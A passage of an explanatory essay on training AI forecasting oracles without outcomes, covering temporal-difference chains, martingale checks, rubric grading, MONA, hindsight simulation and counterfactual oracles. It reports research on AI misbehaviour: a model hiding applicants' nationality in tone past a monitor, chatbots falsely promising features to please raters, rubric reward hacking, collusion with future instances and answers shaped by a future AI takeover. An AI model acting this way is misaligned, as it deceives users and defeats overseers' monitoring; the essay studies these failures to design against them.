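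Wen and colleagues' method worked well on the tasks they tried. On the questions about misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 90.9% accurate after training on its own labels and 92.0% accurate after training on the correct ones. The method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reached 63%. Wen and colleagues also used their method's labels to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

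But mutual predictability can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model didn't already associate good poems with mentioning the sun.

None of the tasks involved forecasting, and the method may not transfer to it. A model may already know whether a common belief is false, because its training text contains the evidence, but no text records whether a fusion station will be selling electricity in 2036. For a question like that, the most mutually predictable labels might just reflect what commentators expect, just as the earlier method picked up Alice's opinion. The search also produces True or False labels, while an oracle has to give probabilities.

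### Connecting long questions to short ones

A developer could try to tie long-range forecasts to real outcomes by linking them to short-range questions. If an oracle that has learned from outcomes to forecast recessions a year ahead gives a 30% chance of one in the next year, coherence requires it to give at least a 30% chance of one within ten years. Some of its skill on the short-range question then carries over to the long-range one.

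The link is loose, though, because the oracle could coherently give any answer from 30% to 100%. If each year had an independent 30% chance, the answer would be about 97%, but independence is an assumption about the economy and doesn't follow from the laws of probability. Those laws also constrain how a single forecast should change as news arrives, which lets a developer link today's ten-year forecast to later forecasts of the same event.

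## The case for scoring each forecast against a later one

Under the fifth proposal, the developer asks the oracle for a forecast now and again at regular intervals until the event resolves. The developer rewards each forecast for being close to the next one, and the last for being close to the outcome. If the oracle gives fusion power by 2036 a 30% chance this December and 27% next December, the first forecast gets its Brier penalty, (0.30 − 0.27)², after one year instead of ten.

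A later forecast can be a better training target than the outcome, even though the forecast can be wrong, and even when the outcome is available.

### Temporal-difference learning

The method is much older than language models. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. He says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects the whole week's forecasts. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's. The usual form of the update is

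V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation (Monday's weather data) and s′ is the next one (Tuesday's). V(s) and V(s′) are the forecasts made in each, and r is any reward that arrives between them. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. In forecasting, γ is 1, because rain on Saturday counts the same however far off it is. Before Saturday, r is 0. On Saturday, r is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and there is no later forecast to add. With α at 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday moves from 50% to 52.5%.

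Sutton uses a board game to show why a later forecast can be a better training target than the actual outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day a position she has never seen before leads to this bad one, and she then wins by luck. A learner trained on outcomes rates the new position as a win. A temporal-difference learner gives it a 10% chance of winning, which is more sensible because the luck came later and had nothing to do with the new position.

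He also tested the idea on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and steps left or right with equal chance until it leaves the row. For each square, the learner estimates the chance that the marker will leave on the right. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, the learner trained on outcomes had the largest error, although it fitted the outcomes it had seen as closely as possible. Pure temporal-difference learning did best when the learner could go over the same walks repeatedly. With only one pass, a blend of the two methods did best, because the pure method passes information back only one step at a time, so a walk that ends on the right changes only the estimate for the last square.

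The chain could also get around the main limit on pastcasting, which is that a current model can practise only on questions that span less than about a year. Suppose a developer has a year of news that the model hasn't seen. Questions that resolve at the end of that year teach the model to forecast one year ahead. Questions with two years left can then be scored against its improved one-year forecasts, and so on up to ten years, all with the same year of news. Actuaries estimate life expectancy similarly, by chaining together this year's death rates at every age instead of following one generation until everyone in it has died. Their estimate is wrong if medicine improves, and an oracle trained this way would assume that the 2030s will work the way 2026 did.

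Sutton proved that the method converges on the right forecasts, on average, for processes like the random walk and for simple linear predictors. The proof does not cover a language model forecasting world events, so it is encouraging but does not guarantee that the method would work there. Sutton also describes a case in which the method fails. Suppose a game position that usually leads to a loss always leads to a win when it follows a certain new position. The learner would miss this, because it judges the new position only by the average record of the bad one.

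### Recursive forecasting

In an April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun instead uses the chain to try to get honest long-range forecasts from a model that can already make them but has no incentive to.

Requiem, Arun's imagined model of 2032, has this problem. Its training rewarded long-range forecasts for looking right. Its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human superforecasters, but its August 7 forecast of the November 7 election is wrong even about intermediate events that a model with its short-range record should have predicted, so lack of skill doesn't explain the errors. Requiem is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for reward that arrives shortly after the answer.

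The proposal is to ask Requiem only questions that it will be scored on within a month. In August, the developers ask what it will forecast in September about what it will forecast in October about the election. In September they ask what it will forecast in October, and in October they ask who will win. Here is how one chain might go for a candidate who wins:

| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Brier penalty |
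|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 55% | September's 65% | 0.01 |
| September 7 | 65% | October's 80% | 0.0225 |
| October 7 | 80% | The win (100%) | 0.04 |

If the candidate loses, the last penalty is 0.64 and the first two don't change. Scoring the August forecast directly would have given 0.2025 after a win and 0.3025 after a loss, but only in November, too late to matter to Requiem.

Working backwards from the last forecast shows why honesty is Requiem's best strategy. In October the outcome is a month away, so Requiem does best by reporting its true belief. In September it knows that its October answer will be honest, so its best report is the average of the answers it might give in October, weighted by their probabilities. For a rational forecaster, that average is its September belief. The same reasoning applies to August. If Requiem thinks September's answer is equally likely to be 45%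 or 65%, reporting 55% has an expected penalty of 0.01, while exaggerating to 70% has one of 0.0325.

Requiem might foresee that its later self will make a mistake, and be tempted to predict the mistake. Arun replies that the later self has a reason to avoid any mistake it can also see. The developers would explain all this to the model, and Arun hopes the method would work fairly well before any training on it.

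The argument depends on the model caring only about the next score. Suppose Requiem cared about the sum of its penalties, and September's news had moved its belief from 55% to 65%. Reporting 60% would add 0.0025 to the penalty on August's link and 0.0025 to September's expected penalty, for a total of 0.005. Reporting its true belief of 65% would add 0.01 to the penalty on August's link and nothing to September's. A less myopic model would therefore update too slowly. Arun mentions a related worry, that the model could learn to collude with its future instances, but is unsure how serious it is. In training, the developer can avoid rewarding slow updates by following Sutton's rule, which moves the earlier forecast towards the later one and never the reverse.

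### What can go wrong along the chain

Everything depends on the last link. If nobody scores October's forecast against the election, any number will do as long as Requiem repeats it.

It also matters who controls that last score. Arun considers asking a model to forecast whether AI systems will take over. If the model expects those systems to control its reward afterwards, it may give whatever answer they would reward. The proposed remedy is to ask mostly about events that resolve well before any takeover, such as the first failures of the measures meant to keep AI under control.

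A measurement can be wrong even when the people making it are honest. Suppose developers ask an oracle which technique will be best at detecting misaligned AI, and plan to judge the techniques on models they deliberately made misaligned. The oracle then earns its reward by naming the technique that will do best on those test models, even if that technique would miss misalignment that arose unintentionally.

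Biases can also add up. Arun imagines a model that gets some extra satisfaction from stating a high probability, on top of its reward. Write this bonus as b × p, where p is the stated probability, and let q be the forecast that the model expects to give next. Under the Brier score its best answer is

p = q + b/2

so every link adds the same amount, and the bias grows linearly with the length of the chain. Under the log score its best answer satisfies

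p = q + b × p(1 − p)

Under the log score, each link multiplies the forecast for an unlikely event by about 1 + b, so the bias grows exponentially. But p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, so for the same b a link adds at most half as much as under the Brier score. With b = 0.04 and a true chance of 1%, ten links would raise the first forecast to 21% under the Brier score and 1.5% under the log score.

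Some errors enter only once. If Requiem is bad at predicting elections, for example, that affects October's forecast, and the earlier forecasts inherit the error without adding to it. Training should also correct a bias that repeats, because each forecast then misses the next one in the same direction, but the correction may be slow. A two-point bias adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty at each link. If forecasts typically move by ten points between dates, a developer would need about a hundred links to be fairly confident that the bias was there.

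The oracle also has to believe that the developers will score it as they said. If it suspects that it is being tested and that no real scoring will follow, it will go back to writing whatever looks good now. Arun thinks this could be a big problem for careless developers, and recommends that they build a record of keeping promises to their models. Like any scheme that scores live predictions, this one also has the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun warns against training a second AI system to obtain favourable forecasts from the chain, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

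### The martingale property

The backward argument assumed that a rational forecaster's belief today equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. A sequence of forecasts with this feature is a martingale. If pₜ is the forecast at date t, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = pₜ

As in self-resolving markets, a forecaster who could predict the change would already have made it.

This lets a developer check forecasts without an outcome. If an outsider can predict from an oracle's past forecasts which way its next one will move on average, the oracle is making a mistake, and the developer can detect it before 2036.

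The check is easy to misapply, though. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that only the average change has to be zero. Suppose fusion power has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, at a constant rate. It has a 3.5% chance of arriving in the first year, which would send the forecast to 100%. Otherwise the forecast slips to about 27.5%. A good forecaster will lower this forecast slightly almost every year, and the rare jump balances the small declines. The forecast for a likely outcome also tends to creep upwards. A 60% forecast might go to 63% two times in three and to 54% the third time, which averages 60%. So a developer can't penalize a steady trend on one question. The check needs many questions, including some on which the rare jump happened.

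*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the property into a simple test. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

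The movement in Requiem's chain is the sum of its penalties. A chain of honest forecasts that starts at 55% therefore has a total penalty of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, averaged over all the ways the news could go. The August forecast would have the same expected penalty if the developers scored it directly, but the chain spreads that penalty over the dates when the news arrives.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

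Wilkinson and Ferro's *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) offers a test of the whole range of a forecast for quantities such as an unemployment rate. The developer draws a random value from the later forecast and notes its percentile in the earlier one. If the forecaster updates properly, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The test can detect a forecaster whose central estimates are right but whose ranges are twice as wide as they should be, which a check on the central estimates alone would miss.

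### Do language models pass?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. A judge model read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the model seemed to hold. They then fitted a line,

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

where M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a claim that the model starts at 80% gains six points at the next step relative to one that it starts at 20%. M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone, which means that the models tended to talk themselves further into whatever they already believed. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, M was never clearly different from zero.

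The average M was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which have no outcome to check. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with a larger M had worse Brier scores. This is some evidence that the check tracks accuracy, but the forecasters were weak, and even those with M near zero barely beat always forecasting 50%.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite fault, overreaction to new data. They had five frontier models choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and tracked the models' beliefs as results came in. The models overreacted on every dataset where the researchers could measure this, most of all to the first batch. The researchers also corrected a flaw in the original score. If the judge misreads a belief of 50% as 55%, the earlier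 belief looks five points too high and the change that follows looks five points too low, so random misreadings make even a rational model seem to overreact. This flaw pushes M down, so it can't explain the positive values that He and colleagues found.

The two results may be compatible, because the models in the first study were only thinking and those in the second were receiving data. But a third study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), gave models news and found that they moved too little. On 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, their forecasts often moved in the right direction but by less than those of the site's human forecasters. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for current systems. A developer can't assume that an oracle errs in one direction and apply a fixed correction.

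Training can reduce the problem in at least one simple setting. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers before settling, even though it received no new information. Fine-tuning with a penalty for this drift reduced it without making the model less accurate. He and colleagues suggest using their score as a training objective too, but haven't tried it. It couldn't be the only objective, because a model that never changed its forecasts would get a perfect M of zero.

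### Questions with no last link

Suppose a government raises the minimum wage, and an oracle keeps forecasting whether unemployment would have been high without the rise. No outcome will ever end this chain of forecasts. If the oracle forecasts 1% at every date, it never incurs a penalty, and it also passes the martingale check. Wilkinson and Ferro illustrate the weakness by imagining a well-made series of forecasts for one event being tested against an unrelated event. The series would probably still pass, because only the final comparison changes.

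Failing the martingale check is more informative than passing it. A sequence of forecasts is calibrated exactly when it is a martingale and its last forecast is calibrated to the outcome. A sequence that isn't a martingale therefore can't be calibrated to any outcome, including one that nobody will observe. A developer could use the check to reject some bad policy advice, though not to confirm that any advice is good.

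The developer could also end the chain with a substitute for the outcome, such as the 2030 verdict of a panel of economists who have studied similar places that left their minimum wage alone. The oracle would then have to predict in 2026 what better-informed people will conclude, much as forecasters do when later forecasters' reports determine their pay. This is more useful than repeating 1%, provided that useful evidence arrives in the meantime. But the chain passes back the panel's errors along with its knowledge. If the economists predictably overstate the chance of high unemployment by ten points, the oracle's best-scoring answer at every earlier date will also be ten points too high.

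## The case for grading the reasoning

A developer who can't tell whether an oracle's answer is right can still look at how the oracle reached it. Suppose an oracle gives fusion power by 2036 a 30% chance. A grader can check today whether the oracle looked up how long earlier energy technologies took to find paying customers, and whether its sources support its claims. The sixth proposal is to reward the oracle for doing this work well, as judged by people or by another model. The grade doesn't depend on the outcome, so a developer can grade advice on the minimum wage the same way.

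Grading the reasoning also helps with the noise in single outcomes. When an unlikely event happens, a grader can still score a careful low forecast above a reckless high one.

### Process instead of outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the general argument in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, even without a record of similar telescopes that had worked, because they understood its parts and the deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun want the same kind of trust for tasks whose outcomes can't be observed in time to use. Their main examples are policy decisions and forecasts over decades, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine. They worry that AI trained only on outcomes will get good at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, and lag at the tasks that would help society handle AI.

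The method splits a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, then check whether each one was a randomized trial and whether its subjects resemble that person. People can demonstrate or grade each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

Ought also argues that grading the reasoning is safer. A system rewarded for a measured result may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. Rewarding each part of the system only for doing its own job well reduces that incentive.

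Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a whole system on one measurable result will almost always improve that result, while the separate steps gradually lose their meaning. Computer vision and language processing both moved to this kind of training. An oracle's developer would be tempted to do the same on questions that resolve soon, where a Brier score is available.

Grading the reasoning has had its best-known success in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a grader trained on individual steps was more reliable than one trained on final answers, but left open whether this would hold outside mathematics. A choice of base rate for fusion power is harder to mark than a step in a proof, which is either valid or not.

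### A rubric for forecasts

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on forecasting in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Their model researches a question on the web in several stages. After each stage it writes notes containing its current probabilities, the evidence so far and what to look up next, then discards the pages it has read and continues from the notes.

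Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage using a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. The rubric covers five areas:

- **Search:** whether the searches look for facts that could change the forecast, and stop when they no longer help.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable, recent and independent of one another.
- **Inference:** whether the reasoning separates facts from assumptions and considers other scenarios.
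- **Probability:** whether the number has a sound basis, such as a base rate, and moves in proportion to new evidence.
- **History:** whether the notes are faithful to what the model found, including evidence against its view.

Each area has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the share of available points earned. A stage that scores 24 of 30 points gets a reward of 0.8. If the judge finds a serious fault, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 regardless of the points. Under its instructions, the judge should not make its own forecast or reward length or the number of searches.

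The model first learned to imitate worked examples on 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 had screened the examples for fabrication, but nobody had selected them for correctness. Reinforcement learning with the rubric then used 680 questions, all of which resolved after training had finished, so their answers could not leak into training as they can in pastcasting.

The main test used 126 Polymarket questions from markets that opened after training. These are the Brier scores, with results on ForecastBench alongside:

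| System | Polymarket | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untrained | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With notes, still untrained | 0.193 | not tested |
| After imitating the examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | not tested |

PPO is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. On both tests, the model trained with PPO had a better Brier score than every other AI system in the comparison, including one with about 45 times as many parameters.

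This is impressive for a model that was given no outcomes during this training. But on Polymarket, most of the improvement came from the notes and the imitation. The rubric added at most 0.015, which could easily be luck on 126 questions. The gain of 0.041 on 229 ForecastBench questions is better evidence for the rubric.

Some of the gain may also come from other forecasters. Under the rubric, a market price counts as a sound basis for a probability, and the model could look prices up. In one example, it gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun", then learned that a main character was half-leprechaun, found a high price on Polymarket and ended at 95%. Using the price was sensible, but most questions about 2036 won't have an active market.

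### Judging a step before its consequences

A grader could also wait to see what a step leads to, and reward it then. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest

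immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. It can involve a lot of work, even a whole research project, but it can't depend on the action's actual results. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats MONA as a new name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun had described.

In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a loan application. The model had to rewrite the application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

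Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. Under MONA, the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so training did not reward hiding a signal in it. The model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

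Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on results. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored its decision, and the hidden signal came back. This suggests grading an oracle's warning about a bank when it is given, and adding nothing to the reward if the bank then fails.

The drawback is that the oracle gets no credit for insights its overseers can't follow. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked that move down.

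MONA also prevents only schemes that take more than one step. A model can flatter its grader in a single answer, and much of an oracle's work consists of single answers.

### Showing raters what would happen

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses that kind of flattery. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see all the features of three products. Suppose the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If raters score the conversation immediately, a chatbot that falsely promises 8K can score very well. With hindsight simulation, another model simulates the purchase, and the rater gives a score only after learning whether the television has 8K. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so a false promise can't improve it.

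A language model played both shopper and rater during training. Afterwards, Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 people:

| Training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People couldn't tell the better adviser from the worse one until they saw the consequences. A panel of policy experts might not do much better when judging advice about the next ten years.

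In the shop example, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K. But to simulate unemployment after a rise in the minimum wage, it would need a roughly correct estimate of the rise's effect, which is what the government asked for. If the simulator wrongly predicts heavy job losses, raters will reward an oracle that predicts them too. The simulation then works like a proxy label that includes the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes with many stages.

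Another objection to hindsight, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that rewarding consequences can bring back schemes like the hidden signal. They think simulated consequences are safer than real ones, because a model can't exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks, but they still prefer approval given in advance. I think fooling the rater is the more pressing danger for an oracle that answers separate questions.

 

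### Rewarding what looks thorough

A rubric has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. In a medical run with a strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

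The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

Other studies found similar trade-offs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training for medical consultations raised coverage by five points and cut appropriateness by 28. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fall systematically as the total rises.

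Better graders partly help. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader in the medical domain, a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned points early in training and 65% later on. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. But a strong grader still follows its rubric, so it doesn't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

Splitting criteria into smaller checks should help too. About a third of the grading errors came from criteria with several requirements, where the grader gave credit for meeting only some of them. In the fusion forecast, a grader could make two separate checks that require no opinion on fusion: whether a cited report contains the claimed date, and whether the oracle calculated the average delay correctly.

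Chai and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they graded each research session as a whole, training with PPO worsened the Polymarket score from the untrained model's 0.221 to 0.238, though GRPO improved it to 0.162. Grading each stage gave better results with both algorithms, but those models also had the notes and the worked examples. A forecast can also pass every small check and still miss the consideration that matters most, such as a competitor that makes fusion uneconomic.

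### Checking the rubric against outcomes

A developer can use resolved questions to find out which habits of reasoning correlate with accuracy, then reward those habits on questions that haven't resolved. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) did the first step in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They had a language model score 55,463 written explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from past cases or oversimplifying. They then used a statistical model to find the combination of scores that best predicted accuracy.

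The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. It predicted accuracy nearly as well on a separate set of forecasts. In the original tournament, human ratings of the explanations predicted accuracy less well. They correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. So human graders are also prone to reward explanations that look thorough.

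This is good evidence that explanations contain information about accuracy. But the score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best, so it might do more to stop an oracle reasoning badly than to make a good one excellent. The forecasters also weren't trying to score well on the 60 patterns. An oracle trained to do so could learn to mention past cases without using them.

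Chai and colleagues found less encouraging evidence in 150 research sessions by leading AI systems, which covered only 30 questions. The systems predicted the outcome correctly about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. The researchers take this to show that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning, but it could equally mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much.

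### What would show that a rubric rewards accuracy

In theory, the right grade for a research step is the improvement it makes to the expected final score. Chai and colleagues write this as

r = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the final reward to expect given everything so far. If a search cuts the expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.16, it deserves 0.05. They prove that such grades push training in the same average direction as outcomes would, with less noise. But the proof assumes that the rubric measures this improvement, and a rubric that consistently overvalues long lists of sources won't become more accurate with more questions.

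The most direct check is to take several attempts by one model at the same resolved question and see whether the higher-graded attempts have better Brier scores. GRPO learns only from differences between such attempts. The correlation of 0.51 is weak evidence about these differences because it compares different people over many questions. The 0.19 figure is more relevant, though it also partly reflects differences between people.

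A developer should then repeat the check during training, since a rubric that works at first can stop working once the model adapts to it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is fitting its answers to the training judge. Both judges may favor thorough answers, so forecasting developers should compare the rubric score with outcomes instead of a second judge's score. If the rubric score keeps rising while the Brier score gets worse, training has gone on too long. A short run may not reveal the problem. Chai and colleagues trained for only about 136 updates, while in the weak-grader medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and then declined.

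Training a second copy of the model with randomly shuffled grades would also help. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially even when trained on spurious rewards. If the second copy improved as much as the first, the rubric's criteria wouldn't explain the improvement.

All these checks need questions that resolve. Chai and colleagues' questions mostly resolved within days, and the tournament's within weeks or months. A rubric fitted to such questions may emphasize the wrong things for a question that resolves in 2036. Recent news matters a lot for a market that closes tomorrow, but an oracle forecasting fusion power ten years ahead may do better to focus on the history of delayed reactors.

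## The case for keeping an answer's effects out of training

The seventh proposal is mainly that a developer should not reward an oracle for a future that its own answer helped to bring about. An earlier example was the alarming forecast that starts a run on a sound bank. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives another, in which a footballer playing for Brazil predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

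It is uncertain whether training would produce an oracle that exploits this. Supporters of the proposal want to avoid the risk by keeping an answer's effects out of the oracle's training, even if the oracle then has fewer outcomes to learn from. Pastcasting already does so for past events. Two other designs try to do the same for an oracle that people consult about the future.

### The counterfactual oracle

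Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding some answers at random and scoring only those. With a hiding rate of 1%, their counterfactual oracle would work like this:

1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system can check later, such as whether there will be a run on a certain bank this month.
2. The oracle answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer.
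4. One time in a hundred, nobody ever sees it. The automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
5. The other 99 times, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the true value and S is the score (higher is better). The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is

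o = E[F | the answer stays hidden]

In the bank example, a warning can't scare anyone if nobody reads it, so on hidden occasions, answering 99% instead of an honest 5% raises the expected Brier loss from 0.0475 to 0.93. Hiding answers only rarely doesn't weaken the case for honesty, for the same reason that checking only a few answers at random doesn't.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the idea also works without a reward function. The developer adds a marker to the oracle's records whenever an answer stays hidden, and always asks the oracle to predict what would follow that marker. The developer can estimate how much the forecast could change events by comparing this prediction with the one the oracle makes when the marker is absent.

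Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on hidden forecasts learned to predict the profits in the hidden case almost perfectly. Its public forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. Under this formula, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on its public forecasts.

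An answer that ignores its own effects can still be useful. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank is sound needs a forecast that leaves out any panic it might cause. Such a forecast is less useful to a driver choosing a road when other drivers will use the same forecast to choose theirs.

### What hiding requires

If a doctor asks an oracle whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, somebody still has to test the treatment, or there will be nothing to score the answer against. The doctor also can't ask a second oracle instead. If the first oracle expected that, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

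Several developers could cause the same problem without meaning to. A commenter on the blog post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that when one oracle's answer stays hidden, the others' answers are usually public. Each oracle would then learn from a world that the others had influenced. The commenter proposes that all the oracles use the same random draw to decide when answers stay hidden, which competing companies might find hard to arrange.

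Random hiding does have one advantage over pastcasting. The scored questions are drawn at random after the oracle has answered, so they are a fair sample of the questions people ask, and the oracle can't tell them apart from the rest. Pastcasting can only use old questions that resolved soon enough.

### Ten-year forecasts

For a question about 2036, an answer given in 2026 has to stay hidden for ten years. At a 1% hiding rate, an oracle that gets N such questions a year eventually produces N/100 scored answers a year, but none at all in the first ten years. Turtel and colleagues used 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label*, which makes a convenient target:

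| Ten-year questions a year | Scored answers a year, after the first ten years | Time to reach 5,120 scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 522 years |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 15 years |
| 730,000 | 7,300 | 11 years |

The last row matches the 2,000 questions a day that *FutureWorld* generates automatically. With questions that resolve in a month, the same volume would produce 5,120 scored answers in about nine months, so the counterfactual oracle is practical for questions that resolve quickly. For ten-year questions, even the last row is optimistic. Thousands of questions about 2036 would depend on the same few wars, recessions and inventions, so they would carry much less information than the same number of independent questions.

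Raising the hiding rate from 1% to 10% would produce ten times as many scores, but one question in ten would go unanswered, and nobody could ask it again until it resolved. Hiding the answers makes the scores more trustworthy but doesn't make them arrive any sooner.

A developer could combine hiding with the chained forecasts described earlier by keeping a whole chain secret and scoring each forecast against the next month's. The early scores would arrive quickly, but the last forecast would still take ten years to check.

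### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues go further in a design they call Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, learns only from a dataset that the developers fix before training, whereas a counterfactual oracle still learns from what happens after it answers.

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to label the data. Software marks each record as either an established fact, such as a direct measurement or a proved theorem, or something that somebody said. If a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent, the dataset records only that the newspaper said so on a certain date. Whether the bank is insolvent becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability by working out what would best explain all the records. The aim is to train the Predictor to explain what people say, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it.

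The training target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, and Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, a set of probabilities that is chosen before seeing the data and favours simple explanations. The training penalty reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question.

The training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning the effects of a model's deployed answers never determine how developers update or select that model. For example, developers can't keep the version whose published forecasts turned out best. If a bank fails after a published warning, developers can use the failure only as a record in the dataset of a future training run.

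The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A user can ask for

P(run | do(publish 99%))

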